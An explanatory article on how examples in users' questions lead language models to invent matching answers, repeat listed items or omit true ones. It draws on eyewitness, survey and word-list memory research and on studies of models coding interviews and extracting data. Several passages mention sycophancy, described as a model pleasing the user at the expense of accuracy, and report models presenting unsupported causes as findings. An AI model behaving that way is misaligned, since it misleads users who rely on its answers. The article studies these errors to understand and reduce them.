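# How example lists in users' questions lead language models to invent matching answers

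## What can go wrong when a question includes examples?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that generate text. When people ask a chatbot a question, they often add a few examples of the answers they have in mind, as in "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries, software faults or permit problems?" These examples, which usually follow "such as", "like" or "e.g.", make up an example list.

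A list of examples clarifies what kind of answer the user wants, but it can also make the answer wrong. A model may present a listed item as a finding, or invent a new item of the same kind, when the facts support neither. Both are confabulated matches, which are items that a model presents as fitting the question although they do not exist, do not fit, or have no support in the source. The model may also leave out a true answer that doesn't resemble the examples.

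### From prompt to answer

The model's input, called the prompt, consists of the question, any instructions and any documents the user has pasted in. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from Sebastian Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation*, the software selects a comma after "Every effort moves you", and the next run starts from the phrase with the comma attached. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of these rounds, since as a rule of thumb 1,000 English words come to 1,300 tokens (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026, *A practical risk framework for large language model use*). The user's examples normally remain in the input for every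 round, as do the opening words of the answer. If the answer begins "The main causes were", the grammar already requires more than one cause.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, by the Georgetown research centre CSET, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which most people and most models will continue with "lamb". The model can answer questions the same way when the most likely continuation of the prompt is also the answer. A second stage, fine-tuning, often uses people's judgements of sample answers to make the model helpful and willing to follow instructions. According to Sharpton and colleagues, fine-tuning also produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

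Neither stage gives the model a reliable way to tell a true continuation from a plausible one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that pretraining leads to some errors even when the training text contains none. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

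That result concerns facts a model has to recall from training. Copying an answer from a document in the prompt should be easier, but the model could still invent one, because it has also learned many common reasons why projects run late, and any of them would make a fluent answer.

### One record, one question, four answers

In an invented example, a short project record lists staff illness as the only reason the work ran late. It contains nothing about deliveries, software, permits or customs. A user pastes it into a chatbot and asks, "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries, software faults or permit problems?"

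| Kind of answer | What the model might write | Comparison with the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | "The record gives one cause, staff illness." | Matches |
| Repeated example | "Staff illness and late deliveries." | "Late deliveries" comes from the user's list |
| Added invention | "Staff illness and a customs hold." | "A customs hold" is in neither the record nor the list |
| Omission | "The record mentions no late deliveries, software faults or permit problems." | True, but the one recorded cause is missing |

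A repeated example is a made-up answer taken directly from the user's list. An added invention is a made-up answer that resembles the listed examples but is not among them, as a customs hold resembles a late delivery. An omission is a true answer left out because it does not resemble the examples. One response can contain all three errors, as when "Late deliveries and a customs hold" repeats a listed example, adds an invention, and omits a true answer.

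These errors are not equally easy to notice. A user who remembers giving "late deliveries" as an example may grow suspicious when the answer repeats it. A customs hold looks more like something the model found itself, since the user never mentioned one, and it may even make the other items seem more credible. Nothing in the answer reveals an omission, so only someone who opens the record will find it.

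"Late deliveries" would be a confabulated match even if some deliveries really were late and nobody wrote it down, because the user asked about this record and the record doesn't support it. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) describes a related distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "Nobody was ill" would. An extrinsic one, such as the customs hold, adds something that the source can neither prove nor disprove.

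The model could also abstain by saying that it does not know or that nothing fits. With this record, abstaining would be a mistake, because the record does contain a cause, staff illness. If the line about illness were deleted, abstaining would be the only right answer. For questions with one right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A request for a list of causes fits that scheme less neatly, because "staff illness and a customs hold" is half accurate and half wrong.

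### Why "confabulation"?

Most people in the field would say that the model had hallucinated the customs hold. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected to the word because a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They preferred "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect and that knowledge, expectations and context help to shape. They conceded that this word is less familiar and less vivid. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation", but caution that although people and models both fill a gap with something coherent, they do so by quite different mechanisms. They do not count it as confabulation when a model reproduces an error from its training text,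 since it is simply misinformed.

Clinicians use the term "provoked confabulation" for what happens when a person who does not know the answer to a question produces one anyway. The term suits example lists because the question itself supplies some of the material for the invention. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a set of such answers collected from people. One person, asked about the contribution rules for a Roth IRA (an American retirement account), made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. Both were wrong, but they used the vocabulary of real financial rules. Although those questions contained no example lists, an item that a model invents to match a list is likewise false but of the right kind.

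Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly, in ways that would exclude many of the errors in the table. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for a confident error that persists through every rewording of the question, every change of instruction and every setting for how the software picks tokens. If any of these changes produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Suppose the model answers "late deliveries" to the full question but correctly answers "staff illness" once the user drops the list. The list held no information about the project, so the shorter question is arguably a rewording of the original, which would make the error a semantic illusion. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits the term to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they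 change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the software's random choices). If the model answered "late deliveries" on every run, the error would fall outside that definition too.

Researchers in the wider field have not agreed on their terms. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. In the broad sense, a confabulated match includes both persistent errors and errors that rewording the question would fix, and either kind gives the reader the same false cause.

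### What the question takes for granted

Someone who asks "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries, software faults or permit problems?" takes it for granted that there were delays. This kind of assumption is called a presupposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) counts phrases with "the", such as "the delays", among the many expressions that trigger one. The usual test is to negate the sentence and see whether the assumption remains. "Staff illness caused the delays" and "Staff illness did not cause the delays" both presuppose that there were delays, as does the question "Did staff illness cause the delays?"

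The list adds the suggestion that late deliveries, software faults and permit problems are typical causes, or at least likely ones here. The user can withdraw it without contradiction by adding "or something else entirely", whereas "Staff illness caused the delays, but there were no delays" makes no sense. Philosophers call an inference that a speaker can withdraw like this an implicature. The question also implies that whoever answers will be able to name some causes, but the user can withdraw that too by adding "if the record gives any". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated presupposing as something speakers do rather than something words do, and on that view the user may well be presupposing that an answer is available. But nothing in the wording commits the user to that, in the way that "the delays" commits them to there having been delays.

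Asking "what caused" the delays assumes that they had a cause. That is almost always true, but the cause may not be in the record.

In the worked example, the project did run late, so the user has asked a true-presupposition question. If the project had finished on time, the same words would have made a false-presupposition question, one that takes something untrue for granted, and the model should have pointed out that there were no delays. De Boer and colleagues give "Explain why vaccines cause autism" as a blunter example of a prompt that makes a confident false answer more likely. Much research concerns false-presupposition questions, but it covers only part of the problem with example lists, because a model can wrongly blame a customs hold for delays that really happened. A check for false presuppositions alone would not flag the user's question.

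A leading question's wording suggests a particular answer, as in "It was the late deliveries that held things up, wasn't it?" A list of examples leads more loosely, because it offers several answers and "such as" leaves room for others. It mostly suggests a category, in this case practical problems that come from outside a project. That may be why a customs hold would fit the list so easily and why staff illness, which concerns people, fits slightly less well.

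### Two kinds of prompt that resemble an example list

In writing about prompts, "example" often means a demonstration, or few-shot example, which is a worked input and output placed in the prompt to show the model how to do a task. Sharpton and colleagues advise that three to five are typically enough where the format matters or the instructions are ambiguous. For the project record, a demonstration might consist of a different project's record, the question "What caused the delays?" and the right answer for that project, say "a burst pipe". The prompt would then contain the source for the burst pipe, but it has no source for the late deliveries mentioned in the user's question. Unlike a bare list of possible causes, a demonstration can also show the model what to write when a record contains no cause, by pairing such a record with the answer "none given".

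A false statement in the prompt is a different problem. If every delivery arrived on time and the user writes "Late deliveries held up the project; how long did they last?", the user has told the model something untrue. Berberette and colleagues use the term suggestibility for cases where a model takes inaccuracies from the user's prompt into its response. In their example, Google's Bard solved a small calculus problem correctly, then replaced its answer with an incorrect one after the user wrongly challenged it and gave a reason. By contrast, a user who asks about causes "such as late deliveries" has asserted nothing about the project, so the prompt contains no false claim for the model to detect.

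Because of these differences, a finding about one kind of prompt may not apply to another. A model that accepts a false claim, or copies the pattern of a demonstration, may well have the same weakness with an example list, but researchers still have to test this by varying the list.

### Why people add examples anyway

Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, explain that examples in a survey question can clarify its scope, show how specific the answer should be and jog respondents' memories. *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions* also considers using them to show whether a borderline case is an acceptable answer. In the project question, the list shows the model that the user wants concrete events, more specific than "poor planning" but less detailed than a log of each missed delivery slot. "Permit problems" also shows that delays caused by outside bodies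 count.

Examples in a question can make answers considerably more specific. Martin (2006), in *The Effects of Questionnaire Design on Reporting of Detailed Hispanic Groups*, compared two mail forms that the US Census Bureau sent to random samples of households in 2000. One form printed examples such as "Colombian" and "Salvadoran" beside the space for writing in a Hispanic group, and the other printed none. About 92% of Hispanic respondents named a specific group on the form with examples, against 80% on the form without. Reports of groups that appeared nowhere on the form with examples also rose, from about 4% to almost 9%, which suggests that people understood how specific to be and were not just copying. The forms also differed in question wording, order and layout, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the examples. Most respondents already had one true answer and did not need to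 invent a nationality.

A model can more easily go wrong when a record gives one cause but the question lists three. Survey researchers worry that listing items draws people's attention away from everything else. A similar concern with models is example bias, the tendency to favour answers that resemble the examples in the question. The term comes from *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of interviews at health centres. The research team had included what they expected to find as examples in some of their questions, and eventually asked the model each question twice, once with the examples and once without.

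## How do leading questions and lists of examples change what people report?

Psychologists and survey researchers had studied this problem for decades before anyone put such questions to a chatbot. Most experiments with witnesses test leading wording or false presuppositions, which are related to example lists but distinct. Survey experiments are more directly relevant because researchers gave some respondents a question with examples, gave others the same question without them, and compared the answers.

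### Witnesses to a filmed accident

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Only nine students saw that verb, while the others saw "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 31.8 mph with "contacted" to 40.8 mph with "smashed", and was 34.0 mph with "hit". The students were poor judges of speed, which left their estimates open to influence from the verb. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one of the two crashes at 40 mph.

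In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of less than a minute that included a multi-car crash. Fifty were asked the speed question with the verb "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they all answered ten more questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed no broken glass. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

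The speed question didn't mention glass. The students who reported it had apparently added a detail that fits a violent crash, much as a customs hold fits a list that starts with late deliveries. Their error was therefore more like inventing a new item than repeating an example. In the "smashed" group, 34 of the 50 students correctly said they had seen no glass, so only a minority made this error.

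Loftus and Zanni tested whether changing "a" to "the" in a question affects what people report. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes their experiment, in which 100 students watched a film of a car accident and then filled in a 22-item questionnaire. Six of the items were the test, three about things that were in the film and three about things that were not. Half the students read "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" The second wording implies that there was a broken headlight, just as "the delays" implies that there were delays. Students who read "the" were more likely to say that they had seen the object, whether or not it was in the film.

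In the same paper, Loftus tested the delayed effect of a question with a false presupposition. She asked 75 students how fast a white sports car in a film was going "when it passed the barn", though the film showed no barn. She asked another 75 about the car's speed without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

A user who writes "such as late deliveries" mentions late deliveries without saying they happened, and Loftus also tested the effect of mentioning something in this way. She showed 150 students a film that ends in a collision between a car and a baby carriage. One group then answered questions that falsely presupposed certain objects were in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered plain questions about the same missing objects, such as "Did you see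 a school bus in the film?" A control group answered neither. A week later, Loftus asked everyone the plain questions. The average rate of false "yes" answers was 29.2% in the false-presupposition group, 15.6% in the plain-question group and 8.4% in the control group.

The comparison in Loftus's paper that is most relevant to example lists is also the least conclusive. The gap between 15.6% and 8.4% was not statistically significant, so she could neither conclude nor rule out that mentioning an object makes people more likely to report it later. The rate was higher after the plain questions for all five missing objects, and with 50 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

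In another of Loftus's experiments, forty students watched a video in which eight demonstrators disrupted a class. Half then answered a question that mentioned "the four demonstrators", and the other half answered one that mentioned "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the "four" group remembered 6.40 demonstrators on average and the "twelve" group remembered 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the number from their question, and when Loftus left those students out, the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50. Most of the shift therefore came from people who moved towards the suggested number without repeating it, so checking answers only for copied examples can miss this kind of influence.

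### When witnesses have to invent an answer

The students in Loftus's experiments could say no, but in 1998 Ackil and Zaragoza removed that option for some of their participants. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure, which many later studies have copied, in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*. Children and college students watched nine minutes of a film with a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a fight. An interviewer then asked them questions about the film, some of them about details that were clearly not in it. One group had to answer everything and guess when in doubt, while the other answered only when certain. After a delay, all of them said for each detail whether they remembered seeing it in the film or only discussing it in the interview. People who had made up an answer sometimes remembered it later as part of the film, and children did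 so more often than college students.

One common explanation is that people judge where a memory came from by its qualities, because they don't store a label recording its source. A memory seems like something that happened if it is rich in sights, feelings and setting, and like a thought if it is a memory of working something out. People who make up an answer to a question about a film tend to picture what they describe, and they can later mistake that picture for something they saw on the screen.

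Riesthuis and colleagues pooled 25 comparisons from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They expressed each result as a Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People who had been made to invent answers later had more false memories, by an average of 0.61 standard deviations. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.00. The studies varied so widely that a new study's result could fall anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05.

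The evidence was weaker when researchers compared separate groups of people. The average effect was 0.32, which is not statistically significant, against 1.12 when they compared different items within the same person. But half of the 18 comparisons between groups set forced inventions against voluntary ones, which lowers the average. In studies of this kind, both groups watch a video of a carjacking and answer questions such as what logo was on the suspect's shirt, when there was no logo. One group has to answer. The other may say "I don't know", though some people in it invent a logo anyway. Those voluntary inventions lasted better than the forced ones, by 0.36. A likely reason is that people who could have declined to answer probably gave answers that already seemed right to them.

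Chrobak and Zaragoza ran the studies closest to a question about causes. Their participants saw a camp counsellor stand up to make an announcement, lose her balance, fall and knock food off a table. Interviewers told some of them, falsely, that someone had played a prank on her, and made them say what the prank was, who did it and how. After a week, these participants showed little sign of believing in the prank, but after eight weeks they remembered it in detail. Chrobak and Zaragoza suggest that an invention is more likely to enter memory if it helps to explain something the person witnessed, as the prank explained the fall. A false cause for a real delay would also provide such an explanation.

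An interviewer's reaction also affects what people remember. In experiments, participants formed more false memories and were more confident in them when the interviewer responded to their made-up answers with "That's right" instead of a neutral "OK".

The questions themselves suggested part of each invented answer. Asking a witness about the logo on a shirt implies that the shirt had one, and Riesthuis and colleagues caution that this kind of misinformation might explain the whole effect. The comparisons between forced and voluntary answers vary the pressure to answer but not the question, so they can't show how much the question's suggestion contributes. Users also combine pressure and suggestion when they ask a model for causes in a project record and suggest some.

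### Did the memory change, or only the answer?

Loftus and Palmer had two explanations for the students' speed estimates. The verb might alter a student's memory, so that they recall a worse crash, or a student who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph might take the verb as a hint. They thought the reports of broken glass supported a change in memory. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, by about 12 percentage points on average.

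In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that experiments on suggestion could not distinguish between these explanations. In one such experiment, from Loftus's laboratory, people saw slides of a car at a road sign. Some later answered a question that presupposed the sign they had seen, and others answered a question that presupposed a different one, such as a yield sign instead of a stop sign. When asked to pick the original slide, 75% of the first group chose correctly, compared with 41% of the second.

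A gap like this could appear even if no memory had changed. Suppose, for example, that only 40 of every 100 viewers noticed the stop sign. Without a misleading question, the other 60 guess between "stop" and "yield", and half of them are right, which makes 70 correct answers. Now suppose a question mentions a yield sign, and 30 of those 60 remember the question and choose "yield". The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right. The total falls to 55, although everyone who noticed the stop sign still remembers it.

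McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the suggested item from the final test. In the example, viewers would choose between the stop sign and a sign that nobody had mentioned, such as "no entry". All 60 who missed the sign would have to guess, and the score would return to 70. If the misleading question had erased the memory of the stop sign for 20 of the 40 viewers who noticed it, 80 people would be guessing and the score would be 60. McCloskey and Zaragoza ran experiments with this modified test and found that the misleading information had no effect. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that unimpaired memory was plausible but questioned whether the modified test was good enough to establish it.

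The testimony is wrong on either account, but how to prevent the error depends on which account is right. If suggestion only fills gaps, a witness who noticed the sign won't be misled, and an interviewer can protect the others by letting them say they didn't notice it. If suggestion alters memory, the interviewer has to avoid it from the start, which is one reason police methods such as the cognitive interview begin with open recall.

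### What respondents assume about a question

Survey respondents have to work out what the interviewer wants, even though they usually have no crime to remember and no detective to please. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, explained how they do this using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect each other to be relevant and to say as much as is needed and no more. Martin derived seven assumptions that respondents bring to an interview. They assume that anyone who asks them a question thinks they should be able to answer it. They read the question so that it makes sense for its apparent purpose and for their own situation, and they answer what they think the interviewer meant. They leave out what the interviewer already seems to know and anything redundant. If the question offers a set of answers, they assume that at least one is true.

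The first assumption helps explain why many people will give an opinion about something they have never heard of. They infer its meaning from the wording and the surrounding questions. In one survey, respondents were more likely to support an obscure "monetary control bill" when the question followed others about inflation, presumably because they concluded that the bill was meant to fight inflation.

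The assumption about offered answers can keep nearly everyone from reporting a true answer that isn't listed. The survey researchers Schuman and Presser asked people to name the most important problem facing the United States, either by choosing from a fixed list or by answering freely. As the survey began, a long cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five people who answered freely named food and energy shortages. Only one respondent volunteered them when given the fixed list, which did not include shortages. That list was closed, whereas an example list introduced by "such as" should cause fewer omissions because respondents can see that other answers are welcome.

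It is unclear from Martin's assumptions whether an example list should do any damage. A person who leaves out what the interviewer already knows might skip the listed items because the interviewer has just mentioned them. A person trying to give the kind of answer the interviewer wants might name them first. Only experiments can show which tendency is stronger.

Loftus tested something close to an example list. In what looked like market research, interviewers asked 40 people how many other headache products they had tried, and added some sample answers. People who heard "1? 2? 3?" reported 3.3 products on average, and people who heard "1? 5? 10?" reported 5.2. Like an example list, the sample numbers indicate what sort of answer is normal. The true totals are unknown, so the higher numbers may have led people to exaggerate, or the lower ones may have made them stop counting too soon.

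### Examples in survey questions

The most direct human evidence comes from experiments in *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, in which the survey methodologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues asked people how much they ate of various kinds of food and varied the examples in the questions. Respondents reported eating more when the examples were commonly eaten foods than when they were rarely eaten ones. Atypical examples changed the answers more than typical ones did, probably because people think of typical foods anyway. Someone asked about vegetables will probably think of carrots unprompted, but mentioning seaweed could bring up a food they would have overlooked or not thought to count.

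Tourangeau and colleagues also compared open questions, where respondents named the foods themselves, with closed questions that listed them. People tended to leave foods out of their open answers, but less often when the question had given those foods as examples. In *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, they conclude that examples seem to make answers more accurate when they remind people of items they had forgotten or were unsure whether to include. This comparison depends on the closed answers being roughly right, but a list can also lead people to report foods they did not eat, so part of the apparent gain could be error.

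Reminders can also hurt recall. In laboratory studies, people who learn a list of words and then see some of them as cues often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no cues. Psychologists call this part-set cueing, and one explanation is that the cued words keep coming to mind and get in the way of the others.

*Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* tests how examples affect recall in a survey of 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The paper predicted that examples help when they point to kinds of event that people do not readily think of, and may hurt when they point to kinds that come to mind easily. For instance, if a questionnaire asks what medical care someone had last year, adding "such as a hearing test" might remind them of a forgotten appointment. Adding "such as seeing your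 doctor" reminds them of something they would have reported anyway, and may keep them from remembering the hearing test. The results generally matched the prediction.

Both sets of findings suggest that the choice of examples matters as much as whether a question includes any. People who write questions tend to choose obvious examples, and those seem to help least.

In *I Say, They Say*, Aizpurua, Park and colleagues (2021) tested for crowding out more directly. In a telephone survey, they asked 1,761 people in one US state what else they were doing during the call. One group heard "watching TV" and "watching kids" as examples, another heard "walking" and "talking with someone else", and a third heard none. All three groups named about the same number of activities, but people were more likely to name an activity if they had heard it as an example. Those who heard no examples more often named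 something on neither list. The urge to give the expected kind of answer seems to have outweighed any reluctance to repeat what the interviewer had just said.

In survey research, the focusing hypothesis holds that examples make respondents more likely to give matching answers without increasing the total number of answers. Tourangeau and colleagues re-examined it in *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions*, with two experiments on ethnicity and one on wine. The wine experiment applied the idea of one of the ethnicity experiments to a different subject, to see whether respondents would copy features of the examples as well as the examples themselves. Aizpurua and colleagues reviewed this work and the earlier studies, and concluded that respondents are generally more likely to report the examples they receive, in both open and closed questions.

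Their later experiment did not fit that pattern. They asked 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media, and added "like Facebook and Twitter" to the question for about half of them. They then showed everyone 15 platforms and asked which ones they had considered. People who had seen the examples were no more likely to have thought of Facebook or Twitter, but nearly eight in ten respondents in both groups had considered Facebook, which left little room for an increase. Both groups also considered the same number of platforms, between four and five on average.

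The examples may also have narrowed which platforms people considered. Of those who saw the examples, 30.5% had considered Snapchat and 19.3% "other" platforms, against 37.3% and 26.0% of those who did not. These were the only two significant differences among 15, so they may be partly due to chance. The examples also lowered confidence in social media. Of those who saw them, 14.3% had quite a lot or a great deal of confidence, against 21.0% of those who did not.

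Aizpurua and colleagues found that the examples lowered confidence among people with secondary education but made no difference among those with a university education. They see this as a sign of satisficing, or putting in just enough effort to produce an acceptable answer. On this account, people who are saving effort consider only the examples, while others also think about the rest of the category. The explanation remains tentative because education is a rough stand-in for ability and most of the overall difference came from Slovenia.

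### A longer answer is not necessarily a worse one

Examples can change an answer in three ways that look much the same in survey totals. A woman who ate cheese, custard and yoghurt yesterday might forget the yoghurt and name only cheese and custard when asked what dairy foods she had. The table shows how she might answer if the question included "such as yoghurt or ice cream".

| What the examples did | Her answer | Number of foods | Accuracy |
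| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helped her remember | Cheese, custard, yoghurt | 3 | Complete |
| Narrowed her answer | Cheese, yoghurt | 2 | True, but the custard is missing |
| Led to a false report | Cheese, custard, ice cream | 3 | Ice cream is false, and the yoghurt is still missing |

The number of foods she reports rises from two to three both when the examples help and when they mislead. When the examples narrow her answer, the number stays at two, although she has replaced one true item with another. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what she ate.

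Survey researchers seldom know whether the extra answers that examples prompt are true. Aizpurua and colleagues describe a German study in which university applicants reported more physical complaints, more sources of information about college and more worries about studying when the questions came with a wide range of examples. Those applicants may have remembered real headaches, counted mild ones they would otherwise have ignored, or claimed headaches they never had. The multitasking survey has the same problem, because a telephone interviewer can't see whether the respondent is watching television. These experiments are good evidence that example lists change what people say, but much weaker evidence that people report things that are untrue.

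A researcher testing a language model can write the project record and then check whether each cause in the model's answer appears in it.

### Recalling a word that was never on the list

Psychologists also test memory with word lists, so they know exactly what people heard. In the 1950s James Deese read people lists of related words and found that they often recalled a related word that he had not read out. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995, and it is now named after all three. A typical list might include "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". When Roediger and McDermott asked students to write down the words they had heard, the students included the missing word for 40% of the lists in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used longer lists. Many students were sure that they remembered hearing it.

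According to the usual explanation, each word on the list brings "sleep" to mind a little, and together they bring it to mind strongly. When the person later has to decide whether "sleep" came from the speaker or from their own thoughts, they wrongly attribute it to the speaker.

Of the human errors described here, this one is most like a model adding an invented item, since a set of related items produces another of the same kind. It happens without a leading question, a false presupposition or pressure to guess. But the lists contain a dozen or more words, all chosen because they are associated with one missing word, whereas a user typically gives two or three examples that loosely suggest a category. The students also had to remember the list itself, while the list in the project question is only a hint and the answer is supposed to come from somewhere else.

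Researchers have tried to repeat the experiment with language models, with mixed results. One attempt found that larger models were not susceptible. Another found a human-like rate of false memories in text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that related words get similar numbers.

These findings may not conflict. "Sleep" and "bed" have similar embeddings because they are related, so a test based on similarity will tend to accept "sleep" as a member of the list. A model that generates text can also use the exact words of the list if they are still in its prompt. The embedding result suggests that a list of related words does point towards its missing member inside such systems, while the result for larger models suggests that they can still report a short list correctly. Neither result covers the case where the list is a set of examples and the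 answer has to come from a different document.

### What carries over to language models

The conversational assumptions are the part of this research most likely to apply to language models. Models learn from text in which people mostly ask questions of someone who could answer them. When asked what caused the delays, a model is therefore likely to give a higher probability to an answer that names some causes than to one that says there are none. Tests on models are needed to show whether they actually answer as if a user's assumptions were true. Satisficing needs testing too. A model that stops at the listed items would produce the same answer as a hurried respondent, but that would not show it was saving effort.

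The benefits of examples may carry over to models less well than the risks. Tourangeau's respondents benefited from examples because they had forgotten some of what they ate. A model with the project record in its prompt doesn't have to recall the cause of the delay, so a reminder helps it less. Examples can still show it what kind of answer the user wants. When there is no document and the model has to rely on its training, unusual examples might help it produce facts it would otherwise leave out. They seem to help people this way, but the human experiments can't establish that they would help models.

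The comparison between models and witnesses fails when it comes to memory. Loftus's students had seen a crash, and she disagreed with McCloskey and Zaragoza about what happened to their memory of it. A model answering from its training has not witnessed anything, and in ordinary use a question doesn't change what it learned in training. If the same user starts a new conversation a week later without the examples, the earlier list will have no effect unless the chatbot keeps notes between conversations.

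A closer match to the witnesses who came to believe their own inventions can occur within one conversation. If the model has written that a customs hold delayed the project and the user then asks how long the hold lasted, the question presupposes the hold, so the model's input now contains a sentence that appears to confirm it.

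## Has the effect of example lists been measured in language models?

A team of health researchers observed the problem most directly, while using a model to analyse interviews. They named it and found a way around it, but did not measure it. Other researchers have measured related effects, such as how worked demonstrations change a model's answers, and their results help in designing a test of example lists.

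### Interviews about diabetes care

In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Sasha Ronaghi and colleagues studied what 12 American health centres did in 19 areas of diabetes care, such as team-based care and transport for patients. They had 167 interviews, totalling about 1.3 million words. They estimated that one person would need nearly two years to code the interviews by hand, which means finding and sorting the passages on each topic. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to do much of the coding.

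The researchers divided the 19 areas into 177 narrower questions. Several of these included examples of what they expected to find, as people commonly do when writing coding instructions for each other. A human coder can read the examples and still look out for something new, but the researchers found that the model "overfit" to them, meaning that it kept too close to what was listed. Because of this "example bias", they asked each of these questions both with and without its examples.

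For every question, software searched the interviews for passages with a similar meaning and gave them to GPT-4o, which had to write three to five bullet points, each with a quotation. A script then pooled the bullet points from all the questions about an area, merged those that used the same quotation, and checked that every quotation appeared in the transcripts. The paired questions could have shown how large the bias was, but Ronaghi and colleagues pooled the two sets of answers and reported no rate. They compared the finished method with a human coder's work on six interviews, but this tested the procedure after the correction, so it is weak evidence of how the examples had affected the answers.

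They thought sycophancy was the likely cause but did not test this, and their procedure allows another explanation. The software chose passages by comparing them with the question, including its examples. If a question about transport mentioned bus vouchers, the search would probably have returned more passages about bus vouchers, and GPT-4o would have reported vouchers more often even without a tendency to please the user. Giving the model the same passages both times would separate the two explanations.

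Favouring the examples is also different from inventing matches for them. If a centre offers both bus vouchers and volunteer drivers, an answer that names only the vouchers is true but incomplete. The check on quotations would have removed any bullet point that rested on a made-up quotation, but a model can still stretch a real quotation to fit. Something like this happened when a topic, such as remote work, was irrelevant at a particular centre. The search returned loosely related passages and GPT-4o treated them as relevant, whereas the human coder noted why there was nothing to find. Because some questions had returned no passages, the researchers had lowered the search's similarity threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, which would have let in more weak matches. They did not link GPT-4o's error to the examples.

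Asking the question once with examples and once without, then pooling the answers, should help with omissions, because the answer without examples can include the volunteer drivers that the other left out. Pooling doesn't remove false matches, because the combined list keeps everything that appears in either answer.

### When the prompt's own text comes back as data

A clearer sign of trouble would be an example from the prompt that appears in the extracted data but not in the document. According to the PyPI page for LangExtract, an open-source Google library for pulling structured information out of documents, models "may occasionally" extract content from the examples in the prompt instead of from the input text.

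In the library's introductory demonstration, the developers mark "But soft!" as an emotion in Romeo's speech at Juliet's window. The user then gives the model a sentence about Juliet gazing at the stars. If the model listed "But soft!" as an emotion in that sentence, it would have leaked from the demonstration. The library looks up each extracted item in the input text and leaves its position blank if it isn't there, so users can filter it out. The developers presumably built this check because they had seen such leaks, but their word "occasionally" could mean one answer in twenty or one in ten thousand. Their warning also concerns demonstrations rather than example lists.

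*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, reports a cruder form of copying from the prompt. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) often returned the definition of the form they had to fill in, sometimes without any values from the document. This error is easy to notice, and the finding may not apply to the largest commercial models, which have far more parameters.

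*Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status* comes closer to varying a list. The researchers had a model read clinical notes about people injured on small vehicles such as bicycles and scooters, and decide whether each patient had worn a helmet. They compared its answers with a text search for set phrases. When the prompt contained none of the search phrases, the model agreed with the text search moderately well, and most disagreements came from misreading wording such as "w/o helmet". When the prompt contained some of the phrases, agreement fell. When it contained all of them, in a session in December 2023, agreement was almost perfect.

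A partial list may therefore do more harm than no list, which matters because users' examples are nearly always partial. But these phrases were different ways of wording an answer, whereas "late deliveries" is a possible answer. The result is also uncertain, because the model did not give the same classifications when the researchers repeated the test with the full list.

### Demonstrations and suggested answers

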